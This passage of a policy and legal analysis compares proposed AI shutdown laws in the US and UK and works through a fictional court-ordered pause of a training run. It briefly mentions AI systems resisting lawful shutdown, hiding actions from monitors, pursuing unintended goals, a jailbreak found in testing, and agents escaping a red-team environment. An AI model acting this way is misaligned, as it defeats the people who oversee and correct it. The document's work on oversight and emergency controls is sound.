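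The procedure is very different. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case there. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would still have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they would only have to register with the department, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a licence.

After several days of criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite part of the draft. It said the wording on which state laws the bill would override was "not precise enough". The change does not affect the requirement to go to court.

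#### The AI Kill Switch Act: an order after an incident

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

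The Secretary could act only after a "covered incident". An incident could be covered if unintended behaviour by an AI system killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage. Incidents that hurt nobody could also be covered, such as a system resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

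*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the June shutdown and the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill does not fit either well. Researchers found the June jailbreak by testing Fable, and the case for the shutdown was based on what attackers might do later, so the Secretary would have struggled to show that an incident had already occurred.

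The Hugging Face attack is a harder case because the definition excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that its agents were in a test. The government could reply that red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet. The sponsors should settle this in the bill's text, since they cite the attack as a reason for the bill.

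The bill also mainly covers systems that are already running. It lists stopping a system from producing answers, cutting off users and shutting the system down, but does not mention halting a training run. It is therefore doubtful that the bill would be useful for an early pause, the kind that would do the least damage.

In some ways it is better designed than the FRONTIER Act. The company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, so it could restart the model if it won. The company would also have to tell users about the order as far as practicable. The government would have to check that the company had complied, for example by inspecting its premises.

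The developer could reach a judge much sooner, too. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, with silence counting as a refusal. It could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, and the text doesn't require it to wait for the Secretary's answer. But the order would have no expiry date, and the court would have no deadline. A company that disobeyed the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

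#### The British amendment: shutting down data centres

In the UK Parliament, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would allow later regulations to give the Secretary of State a "last-resort" power to shut down a data centre or the AI systems in it. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put it forward, and by 3 June it had 11 other sponsors, including two Conservatives.

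The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped compromise important computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life. The AI system would also have to be already available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, which would probably exclude an unreleased model or an unfinished training run.

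According to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the official record of the Commons debate on 16 June, the minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown. Unlike the two American bills, the clause also mentions compensation. If officials closed premises or switched off systems because an operator had broken the rules, or seemed about to, the operator could apply to the High Court, which could cancel the action, change it or order compensation. The clause does not expressly extend this right to the shutdown order itself, so a company might have to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which a court considers whether a public body acted lawfully.

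The Commons finished with the bill that day, apparently without adding the clause. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net". UK Parliament's page for the bill, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), shows the Lords examining it in committee at the start of September 2026.

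ITPro also quotes Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo. He supports a kill switch but says it solves only half the problem because Britain depends on foreign technology companies. His firm would benefit if British customers relied less on them, but he has a point. A British minister could shut down a data centre in London, but not a model that British hospitals were using through servers in Virginia.

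The British government proposed a different power that might help with this. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes amendments that would let ministers order providers of essential services to stop using a supplier's products if those products posed a risk to national security. Ministers would have to consult the provider and the supplier first where practicable, unless doing so would harm national security. Such an order would protect the hospital without stopping the model for anyone else.

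#### The four proposals compared

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act | UK amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Almost the same | An incident has already occurred | Reasonable belief that AI has compromised important systems and poses a catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of State |
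| Advance notice | Yes, unless the risk is too imminent | Not reported | Not required | Not required |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days | Not reported | No limit | No limit |
| Court review | Only after a final order | Before the freeze | Developer can petition within 60 days | High Court can review some enforcement action |
| Status | In two House committees | Circulating in Congress; Anthropic is rewriting part | Introduced in the House in July 2026 | Apparently not adopted by the Commons; similar clause proposed in the Lords |

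### Should a judge decide before the freeze or after it?

Critics of Anthropic's draft think it would make dangerous models harder to stop. Stanciuc reports that Shakeel Hashim, writing for the AI publication Transformer, considered this one of the draft's two main weaknesses compared with the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

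One argument against going to court first is that the model would stay online while officials gathered evidence, explained it to a judge who might know little about AI, and waited for a ruling. They might also be unable to prove a danger they had good reason to fear. If the judge wrongly refused to act, people could die, whereas the government could quickly lift a mistaken freeze. Anthropic has an interest in the question because it is one of the few companies such a law would affect.

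King defends the FRONTIER Act's approach by arguing that the Commerce Department would intervene only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Bullock was praising the bill as a whole and may not support the bar on early court review.

Supporters of the Kill Switch Act also make a commercial argument. Mark Beall, the president of the AI Policy Network, compares shutdown systems to the brakes that let cars go fast. He thinks developers that can control their agents will win customers their competitors can't. This may be true of a switch the company controls, but customers may be less keen on one that officials can use without asking a judge.

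The best argument for involving a judge first is that nobody independent examined the Commerce Department's evidence or motives before the freeze in June. The Twinwin appointment shows that getting a judge's approval need not take long.

Much would depend on how strong the evidence had to be. A competent department could probably show a good arguable case if Anthropic's draft required only that, but the critics would be right if it required the kind of proof needed at trial.

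The answer should also depend on what the government wants to stop. A training run usually takes months, so waiting a day or two for a court would rarely matter. But if an agent is attacking a hospital's computers, an official may need to act within the hour.

A sensible compromise would let an official impose a freeze immediately but require the government to justify it to a judge within a week or two. Temporary restraining orders and return dates already work much this way. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could replace its bar on reviewing provisional orders with a deadline for a court hearing, and freezes would still take effect just as quickly.

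In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that deals more directly with training. The law he called for in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* would let the government block risky training, and would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A standing delay of that length would reduce the need for emergency orders, because a court could hear the evidence during the wait. Axios reported that David Sacks, the former White House adviser who had defended the June shutdown, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control.

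### The constitutional objections

#### Due process

The US Constitution forbids the federal government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a chance to be heard before the government acts. A developer could argue that a provisional order takes away the use of its model, chips and business without first giving it notice or a hearing.

The government would reply that officials can act first in an emergency if a prompt hearing follows. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a mine immediately if it endangered the public. The case supports emergency orders in general, but the mining law required faster review than the FRONTIER Act would. A mine operator who asked for temporary relief had to get an answer within five days. An AI developer could wait 14 days for a decision on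 lifting the order, or 30 for a decision after a hearing, and could not challenge either decision in court while the order was provisional.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) call the due-process concerns about AI licensing "negligible", but they are discussing a system in which developers need permission before releasing a model. An emergency order could stop something a company was already doing lawfully, with customers who depended on it, so the company would have a stronger claim to an early hearing. Mark and Scher also warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow to keep up with AI, which is a reason to let officials act before they have completed every step.

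#### Free speech

Under the First Amendment, American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, orders that stop speech before it happens. A developer could argue that its software is a form of expression, or that a freeze prevents its customers from using the model to write.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They discuss a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal court treated the program as speech, but an appeals court distinguished code that people read from code that only gives instructions to a machine. Other courts do not have to follow the decision, so the question remains open.

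On this view, an order to halt a training run would be the easiest freeze to defend, because it would stop a computation before the model had produced output for any user. An order that cut off public access to a model would be harder to defend, since people use models to express their own ideas, and Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects what people produce with them. A ban on publishing research would be the hardest to defend, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

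Mark and Scher expect courts to accept restrictions on releasing models if the procedure has enough safeguards. The timing of court review could decide whether they do. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film censorship board, the Supreme Court held that the censor must go to court or let the film be shown. Any restraint before the court's decision had to be brief, and the decision had to come promptly. If judges applied the same rule to AI, Anthropic's draft would probably survive, because the government would have to go to court first. The FRONTIER Act would be at risk of being struck down, because it leaves the developer to sue and makes it wait up to 45 days before suing.

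The government's best reply is that the censors in *Freedman* objected to what films expressed, whereas the Secretary would be responding to physical dangers such as a bioweapon. A court might well accept this for a model that was about to help someone build a bioweapon. It would accept it less readily if the order rested on a model's answers to users about computer security.

#### Could a developer raise these objections in time?

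Under the FRONTIER Act, courts could hear a constitutional claim while an order was provisional only if the claim was that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's "structure or authority" under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer could therefore argue on the first day that Congress had no right to pass such a law.

The exception does not clearly cover a developer that accepts the law itself but says the Secretary used it as punishment. Anthropic could have made this complaint in June, given its earlier dispute with the Defense Department. A judge might still hear it, because American courts are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims altogether. Congress could avoid the argument by extending the exception to claims that a particular order is unconstitutional.

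## A court-ordered pause of a training run, worked through as an example

None of the courts in the earlier cases had to decide whether to stop a training run. The fictional example below applies the conditions from those cases to a solvent AI developer with a lawful business.

### The fictional case

Merrow Limited is an English company that sells access to two AI models and is training a third. It is 60 days into a 100-day training run on 100,000 chips, which it rents from a cloud company with data centres in England. The new model will have a trillion parameters (weights) and will count as a frontier model.

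On Monday two Merrow engineers go to the regulator. They bring the results of a test on a checkpoint from day 50, in which the unfinished model gave accurate, detailed help with making a dangerous virus. They also have a message from a manager telling staff to delete the test logs. They say Merrow plans to publish the weights of a preview version on Friday.

The example assumes one invented law, which requires developers to report dangerous test results and lets the regulator ask the High Court for an injunction if they don't. Merrow has reported nothing. On Tuesday the regulator asks a judge, without notice to Merrow, to halt the run for 14 days.

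### Would a judge agree?

#### The right to apply

The invented law gives the regulator standing to ask for an injunction. To get a provisional liquidator appointed, the regulator would first have to persuade the Secretary of State to bring a public-interest petition against Merrow.

Without the invented law, provisional liquidation would be easier to apply for than an injunction, although it is the harsher remedy. A court can close a company on a public-interest petition even if the company has broken no law. An injunction normally has to protect a legal right or enforce a legal duty, and training a dangerous model may violate neither.

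#### A likely final order

A judge could appoint a provisional liquidator only if the court was likely to wind Merrow up. One unreported test would rarely justify closing a company with customers and lawful products. The manager's message would help the regulator more than the test results would, since the Australian judge in the Krejci case kept custodians in place largely because she distrusted the management. Even with the message, the court probably wouldn't appoint a provisional liquidator.

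The final order in an injunction case could be much narrower. The court might order Merrow to finish its tests, report the results and wait for the regulator's response before it resumed training. English judges usually grant an interim injunction if there is a serious question to try, granting it carries less risk of injustice than refusing it, and money would not adequately compensate the applicant, as it could not after an epidemic.

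Merrow's best reply is that a failure to report justifies only an order to report. The regulator would have to show that another 40 days of training would make the danger worse, which is a prediction. Merrow could also test other companies' models on the same questions about the virus, as Anthropic did with the exploit task in June. If those models answered equally well, stopping Merrow would protect very few people.

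#### Urgency

Merrow cannot finish 40 days of training by Friday, so the training itself is a poor reason to go to court without notice. The planned release and the deletion of logs are much better reasons.

Merrow could also move the weights quickly if someone warned it. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to save training runs, lists 25 gigabytes of weights for a model with 13 billion parameters, or about two bytes per parameter. At that rate, Merrow's weights would take up about two terabytes. An employee with a 10-gigabit connection could send them abroad in less than half an hour.

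A careful judge would therefore probably split the application. On Tuesday the judge could order Merrow to preserve everything, to publish nothing, and perhaps to stop the run until a hearing on Friday. Merrow could argue about the other eleven days at that hearing. The regulator would lose very little.

The regulator would also owe the judge full and frank disclosure. If one of the engineers had recently quarrelled with Merrow over pay, the regulator would have to say so. It should also estimate what the pause would cost and say whether rivals were training similar models.

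#### What replaces dissipation

In the Twinwin case, the judge feared that money would disappear. The closest equivalents here are:

- Someone copies the weights to a server outside the court's reach. Access records and unusually large transfers would be evidence of this.
- Merrow deletes its logs. Training software often deletes old checkpoints automatically to save space, so evidence of when the model became dangerous can vanish even if nobody intends to hide it.
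- Merrow publishes the weights, and the public downloads them.

Continuing to train is different because it makes Merrow's main asset more valuable. The regulator would have to justify stopping the run on the grounds that the model is dangerous, and could cite the managers' conduct mainly as a reason to preserve the evidence. If the manager had never sent the message and Merrow had no plans to publish, the judge would have little reason to hear the case without notice to Merrow.

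### The order in outline

A workable order might contain these terms:

1. Merrow must save a complete checkpoint and then stop the run. It must not continue from any of the run's checkpoints, on these chips or others, or train another model on the new model's outputs.
2. Merrow must switch off automatic deletion and encrypt the saved checkpoints where they are. Merrow and an independent technical monitor each hold part of the key, so neither can open the files alone.
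3. Merrow must keep its logs, record everyone who tries to open the weights, and let the monitor read these records.
4. Security staff may continue to protect the systems. Safety staff may test the sealed model on isolated computers while the monitor watches. Merrow's two older models stay available to customers.
5. The cloud company must not supply chips to continue the run or delete Merrow's files. The regulator pays its reasonable costs of complying.
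6. Merrow must not publish or transfer the weights.
7. The court hears both sides on Friday. The order lapses after 14 days unless a judge renews it, and Merrow or the cloud company can ask to change it at 24 hours' notice.

The first term is broad, like the FRONTIER Act's rule on copies and successors, because Merrow could otherwise rename the run and carry on. The fifth works because, in English law, an outsider who knows about an injunction and helps someone break it can be in contempt of court. The cloud company could also stop the run if Merrow refused to.

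Leaving the files in place is safer than sending them to the court or the monitor. Transferring FTX's tokens did not duplicate them, but sending the files would create another copy that someone could steal.

### What a checkpoint must contain

Engineers save checkpoints mainly because large training runs often fail. Maurya and colleagues cite Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model, which used about 16,000 chips for 54 days and failed every 2.8 hours. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, recorded 38,236 explicit failures in three months, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). Even so, one of ByteDance's three-month jobs on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time on productive training.

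The weights are enough to run a model but not to resume its training properly. A checkpoint also needs:

- The optimiser state. The optimiser is the part of the software that adjusts the weights. The usual kind keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the direction of recent corrections and one of their size, and uses them to decide the next adjustment.
- The run's position in its training data and in its schedule, which sets how large the adjustments should be at each stage.
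- The state of the random-number generators, so that the software makes the same random choices it would have made without the interruption.
- The configuration, including how the software had divided the model among the chips.

Maurya and colleagues say engineers must save the optimiser state if they want to restart training. It is also the largest part of the saved data, at 148 gigabytes for the model with 25 gigabytes of weights.

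*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates the total by counting three numbers for each parameter (the weight, at higher precision, and the two averages) and four bytes for each number. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 70 billion × 3 × 4 bytes, or 840 gigabytes. Merrow's checkpoint would take up about 12 terabytes.

The wording of the order should depend on how the training run is saved. The simplest method stops training of the 70-billion-parameter model for 30 to 60 seconds. A faster one copies the data in the background, so Merrow's engineers should wait for the copy to finish before shutting anything down. Another saves only what has changed since an earlier checkpoint, so the save is useless if someone deletes that checkpoint.

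If an official cut the power before Merrow saved a new checkpoint, the company would lose all training since the last one. Each hour of lost training on 100,000 chips would cost $250,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour.

#### Starting again

Restarting would take minutes if the same chips were still available. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) found that about 98,000 chips needed roughly 200 seconds just to reconnect to one another. According to the paper, a run that had to spend 10 minutes of every 18 recovering would train only about 44% of the time. Recovering that often would severely slow training, but a single 10-minute recovery would add little to a 14-day pause.

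Merrow might have more trouble resuming the run if it came back to a different number of chips. Each chip saves its own piece of the model, so the software would have to divide the model again to fit the new number. *Goku* (2025) describes training a video-generating model with checkpoint software that can do this. Merrow should confirm that its own software can before it gives up any chips.

### What a custodian could not check alone

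An insolvency practitioner could take possession of the files but would not know whether they were the right ones. Maurya and colleagues count 204 files in one checkpoint of the 13-billion-parameter model. Merrow's checkpoint would probably have many more, and one missing file could prevent a restart.

A practitioner could use a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, to check that nobody had changed the file since Merrow sealed it. But a hash cannot show that Merrow sealed the latest version. To check that, an engineer would have to load the checkpoint, train for a few steps and compare the results with Merrow's logs. *Goku* explains that reloading the full saved state makes a run reproducible, so the results should closely match. The order would need an exception for this test, which involves a small amount of training.

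The monitor would also need to know what the chips were doing. If Merrow could use them to serve its older models, an engineer would have to tell that work apart from training, perhaps by looking at the traffic between the chips. No engineer could rule out a second copy of the weights, so the judge would have to rely on sworn statements from senior managers, as in the Everalbum and Rite Aid cases.

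Suitable engineers may be hard to find. Many of the people who understand training at this scale work for AI developers or cloud companies, and an engineer from a rival would see Merrow's trade secrets. Maurya and colleagues work at an American government laboratory and a university, so the knowledge also exists outside the industry. But they ran their tests on 256 chips, and Merrow has almost 400 times as many.

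The law firm Spencer Fane thinks American bankruptcy courts will be ill-equipped to decide new questions about AI training data quickly, and expects a small group of experts to emerge who can help. A court that might have to pause a training run should choose its experts in advance, because it will not have time to check their competence and conflicts of interest on the day.

### Custody or an injunction

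| | Provisional liquidator | Injunction with a technical monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Main condition | The court is likely to wind Merrow up | A serious question to try, and less risk of injustice with the order than without it |
| Who runs Merrow | The liquidator | Merrow's directors |
| What stops | Possibly the whole business | One training run, and the release of its weights |
| Who does the technical work | Merrow's staff, if they stay, or engineers the liquidator hires | Merrow's staff, while the monitor watches |
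| Main weakness | The liquidator may not understand the work | Merrow's managers may evade the order |

The injunction is the better choice on these facts. It stops the dangerous activity, does not require the regulator to argue for closing Merrow, and keeps in place the engineers who know how to shut the run down safely. The best argument for a provisional liquidator is the manager's message, since someone who deletes logs before a court case may also delete them during one. But the cloud company is independent of Merrow and could stop the run and preserve the files without Merrow's help.

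If Merrow broke the injunction, the judge could appoint a receiver over the accounts that control the chips and leave the rest of the business alone. The receivership would fail if Merrow secretly trained the model through another cloud company, just as the first receivers in the Twinwin case could not reach money outside the account they held. The court would then have a good reason to put a custodian in charge of the whole company.

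### Could Merrow lose its rented chips?

Merrow depends on its contract with the cloud company. Spencer Fane considers contracts for servers and computing among the most valuable assets of a failed AI company.

Section 233B of the Insolvency Act would stop the cloud company from ending its contract merely because a provisional liquidator had been appointed. If an earlier event had given the cloud company a right to end the contract, it could not use that right while the provisional liquidator was in office, unless the liquidator agreed or a court accepted that staying would cause it hardship. *Miscellaneous Provisions Applying to Companies Which are Insolvent or in Liquidation* sets out the section.

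This protection has a gap. Commercial contracts often treat a winding-up petition as a default, and the petition comes before the provisional liquidator's appointment. Section 233B therefore only suspends a right to end the contract because of the petition. If the court removed the provisional liquidator after 14 days, the cloud company might then be able to use that right.

The section probably does not stop a supplier from using a contractual right to cancel without giving a reason. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google under contracts with a 90-day cancellation provision. Merrow would finish its run within 90 days even after a 14-day pause, so a clause like this would threaten its next model more than the current one.

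#### The liquidator's personal guarantee

Paying for the chips could be a bigger problem. The older section 233 has separate rules for essential supplies, which include data storage and processing. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that these rules apply in provisional liquidation and cover suppliers that help customers do things by "electronic means", a term that is defined broadly. Rented AI chips would probably qualify.

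Section 233 lets a supplier refuse to continue unless the office-holder personally guarantees payment of future charges, as Kingsley Napley, another law firm, notes in a discussion of energy bills. The schedule of exceptions in *Protection of supplies of goods and services* (2020) does not remove this right. Merrow's provisional liquidator might therefore have to guarantee at least $6 million a day, which no sensible person would do. The liquidator could instead offer to pay in advance from Merrow's own money, and Pinsent Masons says suppliers and office-holders can reach commercially sensible deals.

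An injunction avoids the guarantee because Merrow would go on paying its own bills. But an injunction does not trigger section 233B, so Merrow would have no protection if its contract let the cloud company end the contract after any court order. The regulator should read the contract, if it can get a copy, and ask the cloud company to promise not to end it.

### What the pause would cost

As a rough estimate, 100,000 chips rented at $2.50 per chip-hour cost $6 million a day, or $84 million over 14 days. That price is a reasonable assumption for the H100, an older Nvidia chip. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists H100 contracts at $2.10 to $2.70 in April 2026.

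Newer chips cost much more. The table applies other prices to the same 100,000 chips, and converts SpaceX's monthly contracts to an hourly rate.

| Basis for the price | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | $2.50 | $84 million |
| H100, actual rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $92 million |
| H100, median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $119 million |
| SpaceX's contract with Anthropic | $5.27 | $177 million |
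| B200, November 2026 | $9.52 | $320 million |
| B300, November 2026 | $10.85 | $365 million |
| SpaceX's contract with Google | $11.46 | $385 million |

The H100 prices come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the prices of the newer B200 and B300 come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's contract is for about 325,000 chips at $1.25 billion a month, and Google's is for about 110,000 at $920 million a month.

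These prices are uncertain. SemiAnalysis listed the B200 at $3.68 in April, so either the price rose steeply or the two measures differ. But a frontier developer would probably use recent chips, so $84 million is likely too low.

Merrow would pay the rent with or without the pause. Its loss would be two weeks of computing, which it would have to replace at the end of the run. That could be difficult if the cloud company had promised the chips to someone else. SemiAnalysis shows H100 rentals without a long-term contract as sold out from February to April 2026.

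The judge could reduce the loss by stopping the run without freezing the chips. Merrow could then use the chips for its existing customers or try to rent them out. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* shows that some developers do this, although Merrow might struggle to find a tenant for two weeks. But idle chips are easier for the monitor to check, so the judge would have to weigh that against the saving.

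Freezing a whole company would be far more expensive. TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026) reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the agreed computing capacity. Two weeks at that rate would cost about $1.4 billion.

Even these sums may be small compared with the harm the regulator fears. The FRONTIER Act treats $1 billion in damage as catastrophic. An $84 million pause would be worth the money if it reduced the probability of that much damage by at least 8.4 percentage points. At the B300 price, the reduction would have to be about 36 points. A serious epidemic would cost far more than $1 billion, so a much smaller reduction would be enough. But a pause reduces the risk very little if nobody uses the time to test the model.

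### Who could promise to compensate Merrow?

Under the Hoffmann-La Roche rule, Merrow would probably bear the whole cost of a mistake by the regulator. A private applicant would normally have to give an undertaking in damages, and few could afford to. In the Twinwin case, CLYL pointed to at least £50 million of loans, which would not cover even the lowest estimate of the loss here. A campaign group or a worried scientist could offer almost nothing. The judge in the Atom Holdings case excused customers who could not afford a credible undertaking, but might hesitate to do so when the likely loss was hundreds of millions of dollars.

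The private applicants who could most easily pay are large technology companies, and some of them compete with Merrow. A rival might think it worth $84 million to delay Merrow by two weeks, especially as it would owe nothing if the court upheld its complaint. Undertakings therefore deter public-spirited applicants more than self-interested ones, which is a good reason to leave such applications to a public body.

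Parliament could make this fairer with a compensation fund paid for by all frontier developers. Merrow's rivals would benefit commercially from a mistaken pause, so it seems reasonable for them to share the cost. A fund would also make it easier for a judge to grant a pause when the evidence was strong but incomplete.

### Is it fair to stop one developer?

Merrow's rivals would keep training during the pause. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that the length of tasks AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and most of the tasks it uses are software tasks.

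At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that the best public models can manage grows by 2^(*t*/3.6) − 1 over a pause of *t* months. That is 9% for a pause of 14 days (about 0.46 months) and 33% for 45 days, the maximum for a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. These models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours in November, so 9% growth would add about two and a half hours.

If the trend continued, a two-week delay would leave Merrow's models about 9% behind where they would otherwise have been. The gap could grow if Merrow used each model to help build the next. But METR's figure describes the best models from any company, and one developer's progress is less regular. Merrow's researchers might also make up some of the lost time by running small experiments during the pause.

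It doesn't seem unfair for a company that hid a dangerous result to bear a loss of this size. Regulators close a restaurant for food poisoning without closing the others on its street. Judges could never stop a developer if they had to wait until they could stop all of them.

Merrow would have a stronger complaint if its rivals were training equally dangerous models and the regulator had not looked at them. The regulator could partly answer it by asking the other developers to run the same tests during the 14 days. Their results would also show how unusual Merrow's model was.

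Another objection is that the pause depends on Merrow having tested its model. A developer that never tested for dangerous abilities would have no results for its engineers to take to the regulator. If courts stopped runs whenever a test found such abilities, developers would have a reason to test less. The regulator should therefore require every developer to run the tests, and seek a pause without notice only when a developer hides the results.

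A pause could also help a less careful rival take the lead, perhaps one in a country where an English order has no effect. Two weeks is very unlikely to make much difference. But at METR's rate, a 90-day pause would mean growth of 77%, and a court should want good evidence about the rivals before agreeing to it.

### Could Merrow get everything back?

#### The training run

If the regulator was wrong, Merrow could reload its checkpoint and continue training. It would have lost time, money and perhaps some engineers, but it would still have the model. OpenAI resumed training in much the same way after its voluntary pause in September 2026.

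If the regulator was right, the checkpoint from day 50 could already help someone make a virus, and pausing the training run would not stop anyone who stole it from using it that way. The judge should therefore keep the checkpoints sealed until the court decides what should happen to them, even if Merrow can train other models in the meantime.

#### Hosted models

Merrow could switch its older models off and on again, as Anthropic did with Fable, but a business customer that lost two weeks of work could not recover it. The regulator has no evidence against the older models, and the order does not apply to them.

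#### Released weights

Nothing could reverse the release planned for Friday. The court could order Merrow to remove the files from its website, and other sites might agree to remove them too. This would slow the spread, but people who already had copies could pass them on, or train the model further and remove any safeguards.

Merrow could argue that publishing the weights would help researchers and small companies that cannot afford to train such a model themselves. That benefit is real, but most of it would survive a two-week delay. A temporary ban on publication also leaves the chips running and does Merrow little harm, so it is the easiest part of the order to justify. Even a judge who doubted that the training was dangerous could sensibly forbid the release until the court had heard Merrow's case.
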